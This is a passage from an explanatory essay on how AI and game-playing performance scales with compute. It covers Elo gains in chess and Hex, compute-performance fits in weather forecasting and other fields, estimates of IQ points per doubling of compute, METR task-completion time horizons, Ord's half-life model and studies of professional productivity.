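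Some decline in the gain per doubling is inevitable, because a program that already played perfectly couldn't gain from more time. In the online forum post *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass estimates that doubling the thinking time gains today's top programs almost nothing, compared with about 70 Elo points in the past. He gives no measurements, but an older Stockfish test supports his figure for the past. In that test, eight times the thinking time added 218 points, or about 73 per doubling.

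Better software has improved chess play as much as many doublings of compute would. In the one-minute games, Stockfish 14 needs about 16 times as long, or four doublings, to match Stockfish 17. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, an online post about old hardware, estimates that Stockfish 8 would play at about 3,000 Elo on an ordinary computer from 1997, the year IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It estimates that better software was equivalent to 100 to 1,000 times as much compute.

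### Hex, from random moves to perfect play

Search time is inference compute. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured training compute as well, using Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones chose Hex because its rules are simple and the board can be any size.

Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns only by playing itself. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks from a single neuron to 8 layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 copies at different stages of training and had each pair play 1,024 games. The program MoHex plays perfectly on these boards, so he set its rating to zero and measured how far below it each network was.

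As training compute increased, the best rating on every board stayed at the level of random moves, then climbed steadily, then levelled off at perfect play. During the climb, ten times the compute added about 500 Elo points on every board size. This comes to 150 points per doubling, which predicts a 70% score against an opponent with half the compute. Jones rounds this to winning two-thirds of the time, which would correspond to a gap of 120 points. When he instead rated the networks by their games against a single top player, ten times the compute added about 600 points.

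The two-thirds figure matches a toy model that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested to Jones. Each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute, and the player with the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's compute draws two-thirds of the numbers, so it has the highest one two-thirds of the time. Perhaps training gives a network a number of strategies proportional to its compute, and the player with the best strategy wins. Jones considers the match a coincidence until someone finds the same pattern in other games.

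Each step up in board size required about seven times the compute to reach perfect play. Jones could also predict the curves for larger boards from those for smaller ones, and the error fell rapidly as he included more sizes. Predicting new results is a stronger test of regularity than fitting a line to existing ones, and developers use a similar method to forecast a large language model's loss from small runs.

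Jones also varied how many positions the networks examined before each move, from 1 to 512. On the 9×9 board, ten times the training compute let the networks play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the compute during play, down to a minimum of one position per move. In the formula for trading training against inference compute, this puts *c* at about 1.2, closer to Epoch AI's estimate of 1 than to the 1.5 that Ord assumes. Jones was surprised that the two kinds of compute could be substituted so easily, since he had expected compute during play to be much cheaper than training compute. He explained the result by noting that a search has to improve only the move at hand, while training has to improve play in every position.

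Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found that Elo also rises with the logarithm of training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, at similar rates. The pattern can be very regular in small games like these three, which have fixed rules and a clear winner, but the slope of 150 points doesn't predict how much a language model will gain.

### Weather, proteins and oil

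The pattern is less regular in practical problems. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gathered records of performance and compute in chess, Go and three fields with obvious economic value. For each of the five, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute. The table gives the share of the variation in performance that each line accounts for.

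| Field | Gain from ten times the compute | Gain per doubling | Share | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 73 | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 74 | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 days ahead | 0.33°F less error | 0.10°F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein structure prediction | 6.7 points out of 100 | 2.0 | 87% | 5 |
| BP's offshore drilling | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 13 | 85% | 33 |

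The chess figure is close to the 200 points per tenfold increase in speed that the Deep Blue team used when planning its machine. Weather forecasts improve with compute because a finer grid captures more of the atmosphere, though doubling the resolution takes eight times the compute. The average error of American three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. At the fitted rate, the error would reach zero with a billion times as much compute, but in practice some would remain because small errors in the starting measurements grow over time.

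Thompson and colleagues attribute between 49% and 94% of the differences in performance to compute, but these shares are probably too high. As with language models, a line fitted to compute alone also includes gains from better algorithms. They acknowledge this in part, describing the contribution of compute as implicitly including the algorithms needed to use it. For example, if better software let the 1997 computer running Stockfish 8 match Deep Blue with 100 to 1,000 times less compute, the chess line would put that computer's rating roughly 480 to 730 points too low.

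They defend the causal claim with experiments from the fields themselves. For example, American forecasters test whether a bigger computer would help by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours. This is good evidence that compute improves forecasts, but it doesn't show how much of the past improvement came from compute.

The evidence for protein prediction and oil is much weaker than for the others. Of around 200 papers on protein prediction, only five gave enough information to estimate compute. For oil, the researchers had planned to study four companies but could use data only from BP. They also had to correct for oil getting harder to find as companies use up the easy sites, by an estimated 14 percentage points a year. BP's compute grew at a nearly constant rate over the same years, so the effects of compute and difficulty are hard to separate. A small error in the estimated difficulty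 would change the 43-point gain considerably.

### How much a steady slope explains

When performance is measured by a rating or a forecast error, the records support a steady gain per doubling over many orders of magnitude, but they don't establish that the gain is exactly constant. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, in which each doubling changes performance by a fixed percentage. The power law fits about as well as a fixed gain per doubling for weather and proteins, worse for chess and better for Go, where it accounts for 63% of the variation instead of 49%. For three-day forecasts, it implies that each doubling of compute cuts the error by 2.4%, not far from the 3.4% that Kaplan and colleagues found for the loss of language models. The comparison means less for chess and Go, because a percentage change in Elo depends on where the scale's zero is set.

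The choice of measure explains part of the pattern. If the odds of winning follow a power law in compute, Elo rises by a fixed amount with each doubling, and Epoch's index for language models uses a similar conversion from scores to odds. The size of the gain still has to be measured, and it varies even within chess, from about 120 Elo points per doubling for Fruit to 15 for Stockfish 14 in one of its matches. A developer therefore can't assume that a new kind of program will gain as much per doubling as programs in another field, or even as a weaker program in the same one.

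Buyers also can't tell from a known slope when to stop. Thompson and colleagues found that compute in the five fields grew by between 38% and 145% a year. Cheaper chips accounted for much of this growth, but spending still rose by orders of magnitude over long periods, and they warn that the cost of each further gain will rise faster if chips stop getting cheaper. In chess, hardware costs peaked when Deep Blue played Kasparov in 1996 and 1997. After Deep Blue won, programmers moved to cheaper machines, although more compute would still have made their programs stronger.

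## Can the gain be stated in IQ points?

Most people have some idea of the difference between an IQ of 100 and one of 130, but not of a gap of 100 Elo points, so several writers have tried to work out how many IQ points each doubling of compute adds. The most detailed argument gives about 15, a rough comparison with human brain size gives up to 27, and estimates based on test results are mostly near 5. There are good reasons to doubt that the IQ scale suits machines at all.

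### What an IQ score measures

An IQ score describes a person's rank among other people. Psychologists give a test to a large sample, then convert the results so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. On the Wechsler test, the most widely used for adults, a score of about 120 puts a person in the top 10%, and about 133 in the top 1%, according to Scientific American. According to the essay *what ai scores while we can still keep score* (2026), about 1 person in 40 scores above 130, and 1 in 750 scores above 145.

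These ranks become hard to check at the top. A sample of 2,000 people would include only two or three with scores above 145, too few to calibrate a test there. *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)*, a web page that collects AI results on such tests, says scores become unreliable past about 155, even on extended versions. The bell curve implies that only about one person in 8 billion, roughly the world's population, would score above 195.

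Psychologists can also build the scale with item response theory, which Epoch AI adapted for its index of AI capability. This method gives each question an S-curve that relates a person's ability to their chance of answering correctly. Between IQs of about 70 and 145, scores from this method rise almost linearly with scores from ranking. Each extra IQ point in that range therefore multiplies a person's odds of answering a typical question correctly by roughly the same factor, and odds, unlike ranks, can also describe a machine.

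### Fifteen points per doubling

A 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong makes the fullest case for a fixed number of IQ points per doubling of compute. It starts from the width of those S-curves. For a typical question on a human IQ test, the chance of a right answer rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points, though this varies from about 25 to 70 or more. AI scores on benchmarks follow a similar curve, rising from under 10% to over 90% in about a year on average. The author estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold in that time.

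If the two curves describe the same thing, a tenfold increase in effective training compute corresponds to 50 IQ points, or about 15 points per doubling. The author calls this a rough guess and gives a range of 25 to 100 points per tenfold increase, or 7.5 to 30 per doubling.

Going from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds of success by 81, so the exchange rate implies that a doubling of compute would multiply them by about 3.75. Epoch AI's slopes, combined with the gain of 2.8 index points per doubling measured in Meta's models, imply that it would multiply them by only about 1.8 on ARC-AGI, the visual puzzles, and 1.25 on WeirdML, the machine-learning tasks. If 50 IQ points still take a person from 10% to 90%, that comes to 6.7 and 2.5 IQ points per doubling. These two figures are rough arithmetic, not published results.

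Both calculations are probably too low, because they compare a whole benchmark with a single question. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions has a wider curve than any one of its questions, so it takes more compute to cross. The benchmark's width may also reflect how hard its designers chose to make it. Together, these problems make a match between two average widths weak evidence for 15, though neither helps much in finding the right number.

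The author admits that human brains pose another difficulty. At this rate, the spread of human IQ from 55 to 145 would correspond to nearly two orders of magnitude of compute, but brains differ far less than that in size and energy use. The author suggests that people may differ in how efficiently their brains learn, or in how much of the brain they use for abstract thought. If so, IQ differences between people come mostly from something other than compute, and the human scale is a poor guide to the gain from more compute.

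### Thirty points for the cost of running a larger model

A more capable model usually costs more to run, and the LessWrong author gives a separate rate for this, based on the Chinchilla rule. Under that rule, a model with twice the parameters needs twice the training tokens, and so four times the training compute. Those two doublings are worth 30 IQ points at the author's rate. The compute needed to produce one token depends only on the parameters, so it doubles. Each doubling of running cost therefore corresponds to a gain of 30 points, and a tenfold increase to a gain of 100.

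The compute needed to run a model grows as the square root of the compute used to train it. By this rule, the compute that runs a million copies of a model with an IQ of 140 could run about 3 million copies of a model with an IQ of 90. The author doubts that developers can keep finding suitable training text as models grow, because text written by people with IQs between 50 and 150 is a poor source for teaching a model to perform at an IQ of 200.

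The rate of 30 applies only to larger models. Longer reasoning and repeated attempts usually bring smaller gains, which depend on the task. The rate also assumes that developers train every model according to the Chinchilla rule, which they often don't.

A reader of the essay objected that small models do much better than the rule predicts. The open model GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and uses about 40 billion of them for each token. Its smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, has 320 billion and uses about 18 billion. The rule predicts a gap of about 35 IQ points between them. The reader thought the gap was much smaller, but had not measured it.

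The author answered with scores from the tests described below, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got 130 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 got 113. Opus costs 2.5 times as much per token, so if price tracks compute, the rule predicts a gap of 40 points rather than 17. The author suspects that distillation explains the difference. A developer who trains a small model on a larger one's output can concentrate on skills that customers want, and the small model learns more from the larger one's full set of probabilities for each next token than it would from the plain text. These are good reasons for the gap to be smaller than predicted. But a rate of 15 to 20 points per order of magnitude of training compute, about a third of the author's guess, predicts a gap of 12 to 16 points without distillation.

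### Scores on a test that models haven't seen

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from TrackingAI, a website run by the journalist Maxim Lott, which gives models two tests. One is the public test of Mensa Norway, a branch of the high-IQ society. Its questions may be in the models' training text. After OpenAI's o1 answered 25 of the 35 public questions correctly in 2024, Lott wrote new questions and kept them off the internet, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. On this offline test, o1 still outscored the other models.

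The LessWrong author estimates that the best offline score rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, that is 4.5 to 6 points per doubling, a third of the guess.

Newer scores are higher but don't change the rate much. In July 2026, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, reached 136 on the offline test, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). Claude Fable 5 scored 130, while the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna Max and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between about 117 and 123. OpenAI's o3 had scored 116 in April 2025, so the best OpenAI score rose 20 points in 15 months, a rate of 16 points a year.

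Sam Altman described about the same pace in 2025, saying that AI seemed to him to gain about one standard deviation of IQ, or 15 points, each year. This was his impression, so its agreement with the offline scores adds little evidence.

Converting points per year to points per doubling depends on how quickly methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that they improve about sixfold a year, which together with 4.4-fold annual growth in compute makes effective compute grow about 26-fold a year. A gain of 15 to 20 points a year would then be only 3.2 to 4.2 points per doubling of effective compute.

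### Does uneven ability hide the progress?

The LessWrong author thinks the offline results understate the true rate, and so treats 15 to 20 points a year as a lower bound. The reason given is that a model's skills are much more uneven than those of a person with the same total score. The model starts answering questions correctly early in its strong areas, but still misses questions in its weak areas long after an evenly skilled test-taker would have mastered them. Its total score therefore rises more slowly than its ability.

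Uneven skills can make a model's measured IQ rise more slowly than its average ability, but they would have to be very uneven to hide two-thirds of the progress. Suppose a test has questions spread evenly in difficulty from IQ 70 to 145, each with an S-curve 50 points wide, and a model is 30 points better than its average on half of them and 30 points worse on the rest. In the middle of the range, its measured IQ would rise roughly 30% more slowly than its average ability. For measured IQ to rise only a third as fast, the two sets of skills would have to be more than 90 points apart.

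Measured gaps between skills tend to be smaller. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*, describes a University of California, Irvine study that gave 18 older models a 1996 set of IQ tests with 14 categories of question. The strongest models scored about 125 on text questions and 103 on visual ones, a gap of 22 points. Scores on some single skills were much lower. No model could count shapes hidden inside a larger pattern, and none got more than 20% of the missing-number puzzles right. If those gaps hold for newer models, uneven ability could raise the estimate from 5 points per doubling to perhaps 7, but reaching 15 would take some other factor.

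The same study allows a crude check. Models with around 7 billion parameters scored between 89 and 110, and the largest models scored between 111 and 131, a difference of about 21 points. If the small models used as much training compute as Meta's Llama 2-7B and the large ones as much as GPT-4, they were about eight doublings apart, which gives 2.7 points per doubling. The actual compute of several of these models is unknown, so this figure indicates only the rough size of the gain.

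### Estimates from exams and brains

*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams for which the spread of human scores is known. It converts the models' percentiles into standard deviations and takes the difference. GPT-4 was ahead by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT college entrance exam, 1.2 on the law school admission test and 1.9 on a calculus exam. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, so the gain is around one standard deviation per tenfold increase. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 also improved by about one standard deviation each on competitive programming and on the AIME maths exam.

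The essay estimates a gain of 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude, with "huge error bars". These standard deviations measure the spread within a profession, not IQ. If each one is counted as 15 IQ points anyway, the gain is 18 points per order of magnitude, or 5.4 per doubling.

Its author also tried brain size and got a much higher figure. People differ in brain volume by about 12% per standard deviation, so a tenfold larger brain would be about 20 standard deviations above average. One standard deviation of brain size goes with about 0.3 standard deviations of IQ, so the tenfold increase would add 6 standard deviations, or 90 IQ points. If ten times the compute allows a model only about three times larger, as under the Chinchilla rule, the gain falls to 3 standard deviations. Together, the two cases give a range of 14 to 27 points per doubling of compute, which includes the LessWrong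 guess. But the method takes a weak correlation, measured over differences of around 12%, and extends it to a factor of ten. The correlation may also partly reflect better health and genes in people with bigger brains. The author gives this estimate little weight, though it raised the final one somewhat.

The table compares the estimates. Rates that depend on time assume effective compute grows tenfold a year, and many figures in the last column are conversions of published ones.

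| Basis of the estimate | IQ points per doubling of training compute |
|---|---|
| Width of S-curves, people against benchmarks (LessWrong) | 15 (7.5 to 30) |
| Human brain size and IQ (Redwood Research) | 14 to 27 |
| Human exams, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and later models (Redwood Research) | 5.4 |
| Offline IQ test, early 2024 to mid-2026 | 4.5 to 6 |
| Offline IQ test, o3 to GPT-5.6 | 4.8 |
| Altman's remark | 4.5 |
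| Small against large models in the Irvine study | 2.7 |
| Epoch AI's slopes for ARC-AGI and WeirdML | 6.7 and 2.5 |

The estimates based on models' scores are all under 7 IQ points, and the two much higher estimates rely on an analogy with people, so a working figure of about 5 is easier to defend than 15. However, the low estimates share a weakness, which is that they all treat the models as if they had a single IQ.

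### The same model, 72 points apart

A model's score on TrackingAI can depend heavily on how the questions are presented. The 35 puzzles are pictures of patterns. Models that accept images get the originals, and the others get a description in words, according to Mreža's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026). If a model refuses to answer, TrackingAI may ask up to ten times and count the latest reply. In the April 2026 results in Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* (2026), GPT-5.4 Pro scored 145 with images and 73 with text, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82 with images and 130 with text. GPT-5.4 Pro's 72-point gap between the two formats equals almost five doublings of compute at the LessWrong rate, and more than 14 at 5 points per doubling.

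Instructions also affect the score. The Irvine researchers tested three modes of Microsoft's Bing Chat that ran on the same model with different hidden instructions. The creative mode scored up to 132, and the balanced mode did worst.

Leaked questions can also raise scores. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported that o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 on Lott's offline test. Harder offline questions may explain part of that difference. Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) reports a gap in the other direction for GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 130 offline and 73 on the public test. Ekonomim's table lists 73 as GPT-5.4 Pro's text score, so Money.bg may have mixed up the two models.

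The public test is also too short to track the best models. If 145 is a perfect score and o1's 25 correct answers were worth about 120, each further question is worth 2 or 3 points, and a model that scores 145 can't show any further gain. In 2024, Lott forecast that a model would get every question right in another four to ten years, according to FinTech Futures' *Cartoon*. Two models scored 145 about two years later.

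### One number for many skills

Psychologists use a single number for people because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on quite different ones. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at arithmetic. Critics of an "AI IQ" argue that machines show no such pattern, since AI mastered chess long before conversation, and language models passed professional exams while still miscounting the letters in a word. In 2003, Pritam Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a simple program that did quite well on standard IQ tests and could do nothing else.

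This argument is weaker than it was, because Epoch AI's index gives each model a single number that predicts most of its benchmark scores fairly well. But AI models have all improved over the same few years, and any abilities that rise with time will look correlated. In people, the correlation appears among individuals of the same age, which makes it far better evidence of one underlying ability.

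Measuring AI by how rare an equally good person would be gives yet another answer. *what ai scores while we can still keep score* applies this to mathematics, using an American age group of 4.1 million. About 7,000 of them, or 1 in 600, qualify for the AIME each year, which corresponds to a "Math-IQ" of 144. OpenAI's o1 reached that level in 2024. A perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad corresponds to 177, and AI systems from two Chinese companies achieved it in July 2026. GPT-5.6 scored 136 offline that same month.

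These figures depend heavily on who enters. Most of the 4.1 million never try for the contests, so the number who could have qualified is unknown. The essay's IQ figure of 170 for a place on the American team depends on the rule that each country sends six people. Sending twelve would lower the figure without making anyone less able. A perfect IMO score also gives only a minimum estimate of a system's ability, because the system might have solved harder problems.

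IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that even a comparison on "most tasks" leaves open which tasks count and which people set the standard. For a buyer, this matters more than how many IQ points each doubling of compute adds, because a model with an offline IQ of 136 may still be hopeless at a job that a person with an IQ of 100 does every day.

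### What an IQ of 300 could mean

An IQ of 300 is meaningless as a rank, because it would belong to one person in about 10⁴⁰ and no population is that large. The LessWrong post extends the scale using odds. If a 50-point gain raises a test-taker's success rate on a set of questions from 10% to 90%, someone 100 points ahead would get about 99% on questions where the other got about 1%. A score of 300 could then have a definite meaning even if no person has that score.

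If each doubling of compute multiplies the odds of success on a typical question by the same factor, and an IQ point is defined as a fixed factor in those odds, then each doubling adds the same number of points. The gain is constant partly because of the choice of scale, as it is with Elo. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an online essay about measuring AI, makes the related point that people seldom care about a score itself, only about what it stands for.

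The number of IQ points gained from each tenfold increase in effective compute has to be measured, and the current uncertainty about it makes a large difference to forecasts. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, a gain of 50 points per tenfold increase would take the best models from 136 to 300 in a little over three years. At the rate measured on the offline test, it would take eight to eleven years. The LessWrong author expects 300 to 500 in mathematics and programming by the early 2030s, and less in subjects where good new training data is harder to make.

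The author also describes an experiment that could narrow the range. Researchers would write new IQ questions, keep them unpublished, and give them to a large group of people to find the width of each question's S-curve in IQ points. They would then give the same questions to many models and measure the width in doublings of effective compute. Dividing the first width by the second for each question would give the number of IQ points gained per doubling. The author found no one who had done this properly.

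## Does each doubling add the same amount of useful work?

The answer depends on how one measures work. The length of the tasks that models can finish has grown exponentially. Professionals who use the models have sped up by a few percent with each doubling of compute. Even the best models rarely produce work that an employer would accept without changes.

### Measuring ability in hours

METR introduced the time horizon in 2025 because benchmark scores gave little idea of what a model could do in real life. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks and had AI agents attempt the same ones. They then fitted an S-curve to each agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they usually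 finish several times faster than people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put GPT-5's horizon in 2025 at about 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50% success rate and 26 minutes for an 80% success rate. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Its 80% horizon was about 4 hours, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

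METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. In January, METR (2026) revised the measurements with more tasks and found a faster recent trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about that revision, puts the horizon's growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Later estimates are closer to doubling every four months, or eightfold growth a year.

### How equal steps become doublings

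Training compute grows about 4.4-fold a year, or 2.1 doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows roughly as compute to the power 0.8. If it doubles every four months, the power is 1.4. But these figures attribute gains from better methods to compute. If effective compute grows 26-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the powers fall to about 0.36 and 0.64.

Epoch AI's capability index gives another estimate. A doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 5 points on the index, and a doubling of training compute within Meta's model families adds about 2.8 points. The horizon should therefore grow as compute to the power 0.56, which means that doubling compute would lengthen it by a factor of about 1.5, and doubling the horizon would take about three and a half times the compute. This estimate combines two published rates, and nobody has measured the relationship directly.

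The index and the horizon describe the same progress, but the index rises by equal steps while the horizon grows by equal factors. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* explains this by treating the logarithm of a task's length as an Elo rating. So each time a model gains a fixed number of points, the length of task it completes half the time grows by a fixed factor.

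The exponential trend therefore depends on using hours as the unit, and equal increases in hours don't always add equal difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, extends Brock's objection about unequal steps to every measure of AI ability.

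### METR's warnings about long tasks

METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used for its May 2026 figures. Naam describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the strongest models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd extrapolated this figure from Anthropic's internal capability index, so it is not direct evidence that models complete such tasks reliably.

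The human times are uncertain too. METR's testers averaged about five years of experience but knew little about each project, and someone already familiar with the code would probably finish sooner. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't rule out.

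METR also chose tasks that a computer can score. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks and their success dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update based on a wider range of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that took judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, for example, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

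### Ord's half-life

A model that completes half of all 16-hour tasks could still be far too unreliable to leave alone for a week. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate this. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need, and that one failure ruins the task. Its chance of success is then

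*chance of success = 2^(−t / h)*

where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% horizon. Like a radioactive sample, its chance halves with each half-life. An agent with a half-life of 16 hours succeeds on 25% of 32-hour tasks and 6% of 64-hour tasks.

Agents are highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. The 80% horizon is about a third of the half-life, and the 99% horizon is one sixty-ninth of it, or 14 minutes for an agent with a 16-hour half-life. To finish a 40-hour task 99% of the time, an agent would need a half-life of about 2,760 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Getting there from 16 hours would take about 7.4 doublings of the half-life, or two and a half years at four months per doubling. If the half-life grows as compute to the power of 0.56, getting there with compute alone would take 13 doublings of compute, or about 10,000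 times as much.

METR's figures only roughly fit this model, which predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5. METR measured 26. A bigger problem is that agents don't fail at random. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had the same failure rate on every task, it would succeed all six times on at most about 7% of them. Success depends largely on the particular task, so a user who learns which tasks an AI model can do could rely on it for much longer ones than the half-life suggests.

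### What happens if compute grows more slowly

Several forecasts assume that growth in the horizon will slow if growth in compute does. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker assume that better methods also depend on compute, because researchers need it for experiments. Since the horizon and compute both grew exponentially at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they conclude that growth in the horizon must be proportional to growth in compute. Under OpenAI's projections of its own compute, models would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend implies. The result depends heavily on their assumption about methods, which excludes the possibility that AI speeds up research without additional compute.

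*METR Time Horizons* forecasts that growth in the time horizon will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes a sizable share of compute. It gives the same reason as Ord, that inexpensive increases in RL training are running out. Windows on Theory calls it a tautology that exponential growth in inputs cannot be sustained forever, but it reported no sign of investment slowing.

### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

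AI companies have begun to measure their agents on the work their own researchers do. The November 2026 update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* covers tasks that would take a person two to eight hours. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two- to four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks. The rate also varied with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

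Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to allow for unclear or impossible requests. On METR's tasks, Mythos Preview reached 4 hours at the same success rate, about 15 times the OpenAI figure. Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly wrong, and that the gap is growing.

OpenAI's figures support Naam more on the size of the gap than on its growth. Doubling a task's length halved an agent's odds of success in March and cut them by a little over a third by October. With either slope, the rise from 23% to 46% implies that the horizon doubled every three to five months, about METR's pace. Both could be right, because Naam's claim covers the 80% level between June and October, while this calculation covers the whole period near the 50% level. Researchers may also have changed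 which tasks they gave to agents.

OpenAI's results also don't fit a single half-life. Under Ord's model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks should fall to about 21% on the longer ones, but the measured rate was 35%. In March, the model would have predicted 5%, and the measured rate was 13%. Success falls more slowly with task length than the model predicts, but it is also lower on short tasks, where unclear requests can cause failure even when little work is involved.

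### How much faster people work

The economist Ali Merali measured the link between compute and productivity more directly. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, either with help from one of 13 models that differed in training compute or with no model. Merali registered the design in advance. For every tenfold increase in compute, translators finished 12.3% faster, their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations, and they earned 16.1% more per minute, including bonuses for quality.

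Each doubling of compute cut the time translators took by about 4% and raised their earnings per minute by about 4.6%. This means earnings per minute grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.065. The power would be 1 if earnings per minute doubled whenever compute doubled.

That rate alone doesn't determine whether a larger model pays for itself, because millions of people can use the model once it is trained. If a developer doubles a $1 billion training budget, a 4.6% gain covers the extra $1 billion when the model's users produce about $22 billion of work, provided the developer can collect the whole gain.

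Merali's second experiment, published in December 2025, had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do professional tasks with one of 13 models. Each year of model progress cut the time they needed by 8%. Merali attributed 56% of the gain to more compute and 44% to better methods. With compute growing 4.4-fold a year, its share of the gain comes to about 2% less time per doubling. Gains were larger on analytical tasks than on tasks where the model had to use tools over several steps.

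Both studies measured people who stayed in charge of the work. A person still has to read the request, check the answer and fix it, and a better model speeds up only part of that work. The experiments provide little evidence about what happens when a model can do the whole job alone.

### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested whether models could replace its staff. In early 2026, the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks from Epoch's own work, chosen because they required planning and taste. The agents failed all three, though Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

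Epoch then built a larger test of 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the tasks required models to find context and use tools, as Epoch's staff must. Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to human work. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led six models with an average of 65% of the available marks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that AI could "not yet" automate Epoch's work.

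On 17 November, Epoch AI published test results for six models, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's capability index. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-5 scored 150, so the best models had gained 24 points without becoming good enough to replace a colleague. The test covers only one small organisation, whose research may be harder to automate than most office work.

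Scores are also low on other tests of finished work. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video editing, that an AI completes at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent scored 2.5% when the index began, and that Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%. The same company's previous model, Opus 4.8, scored 8.3%. The newer results also used better software around the models, which may account for some of the gain.

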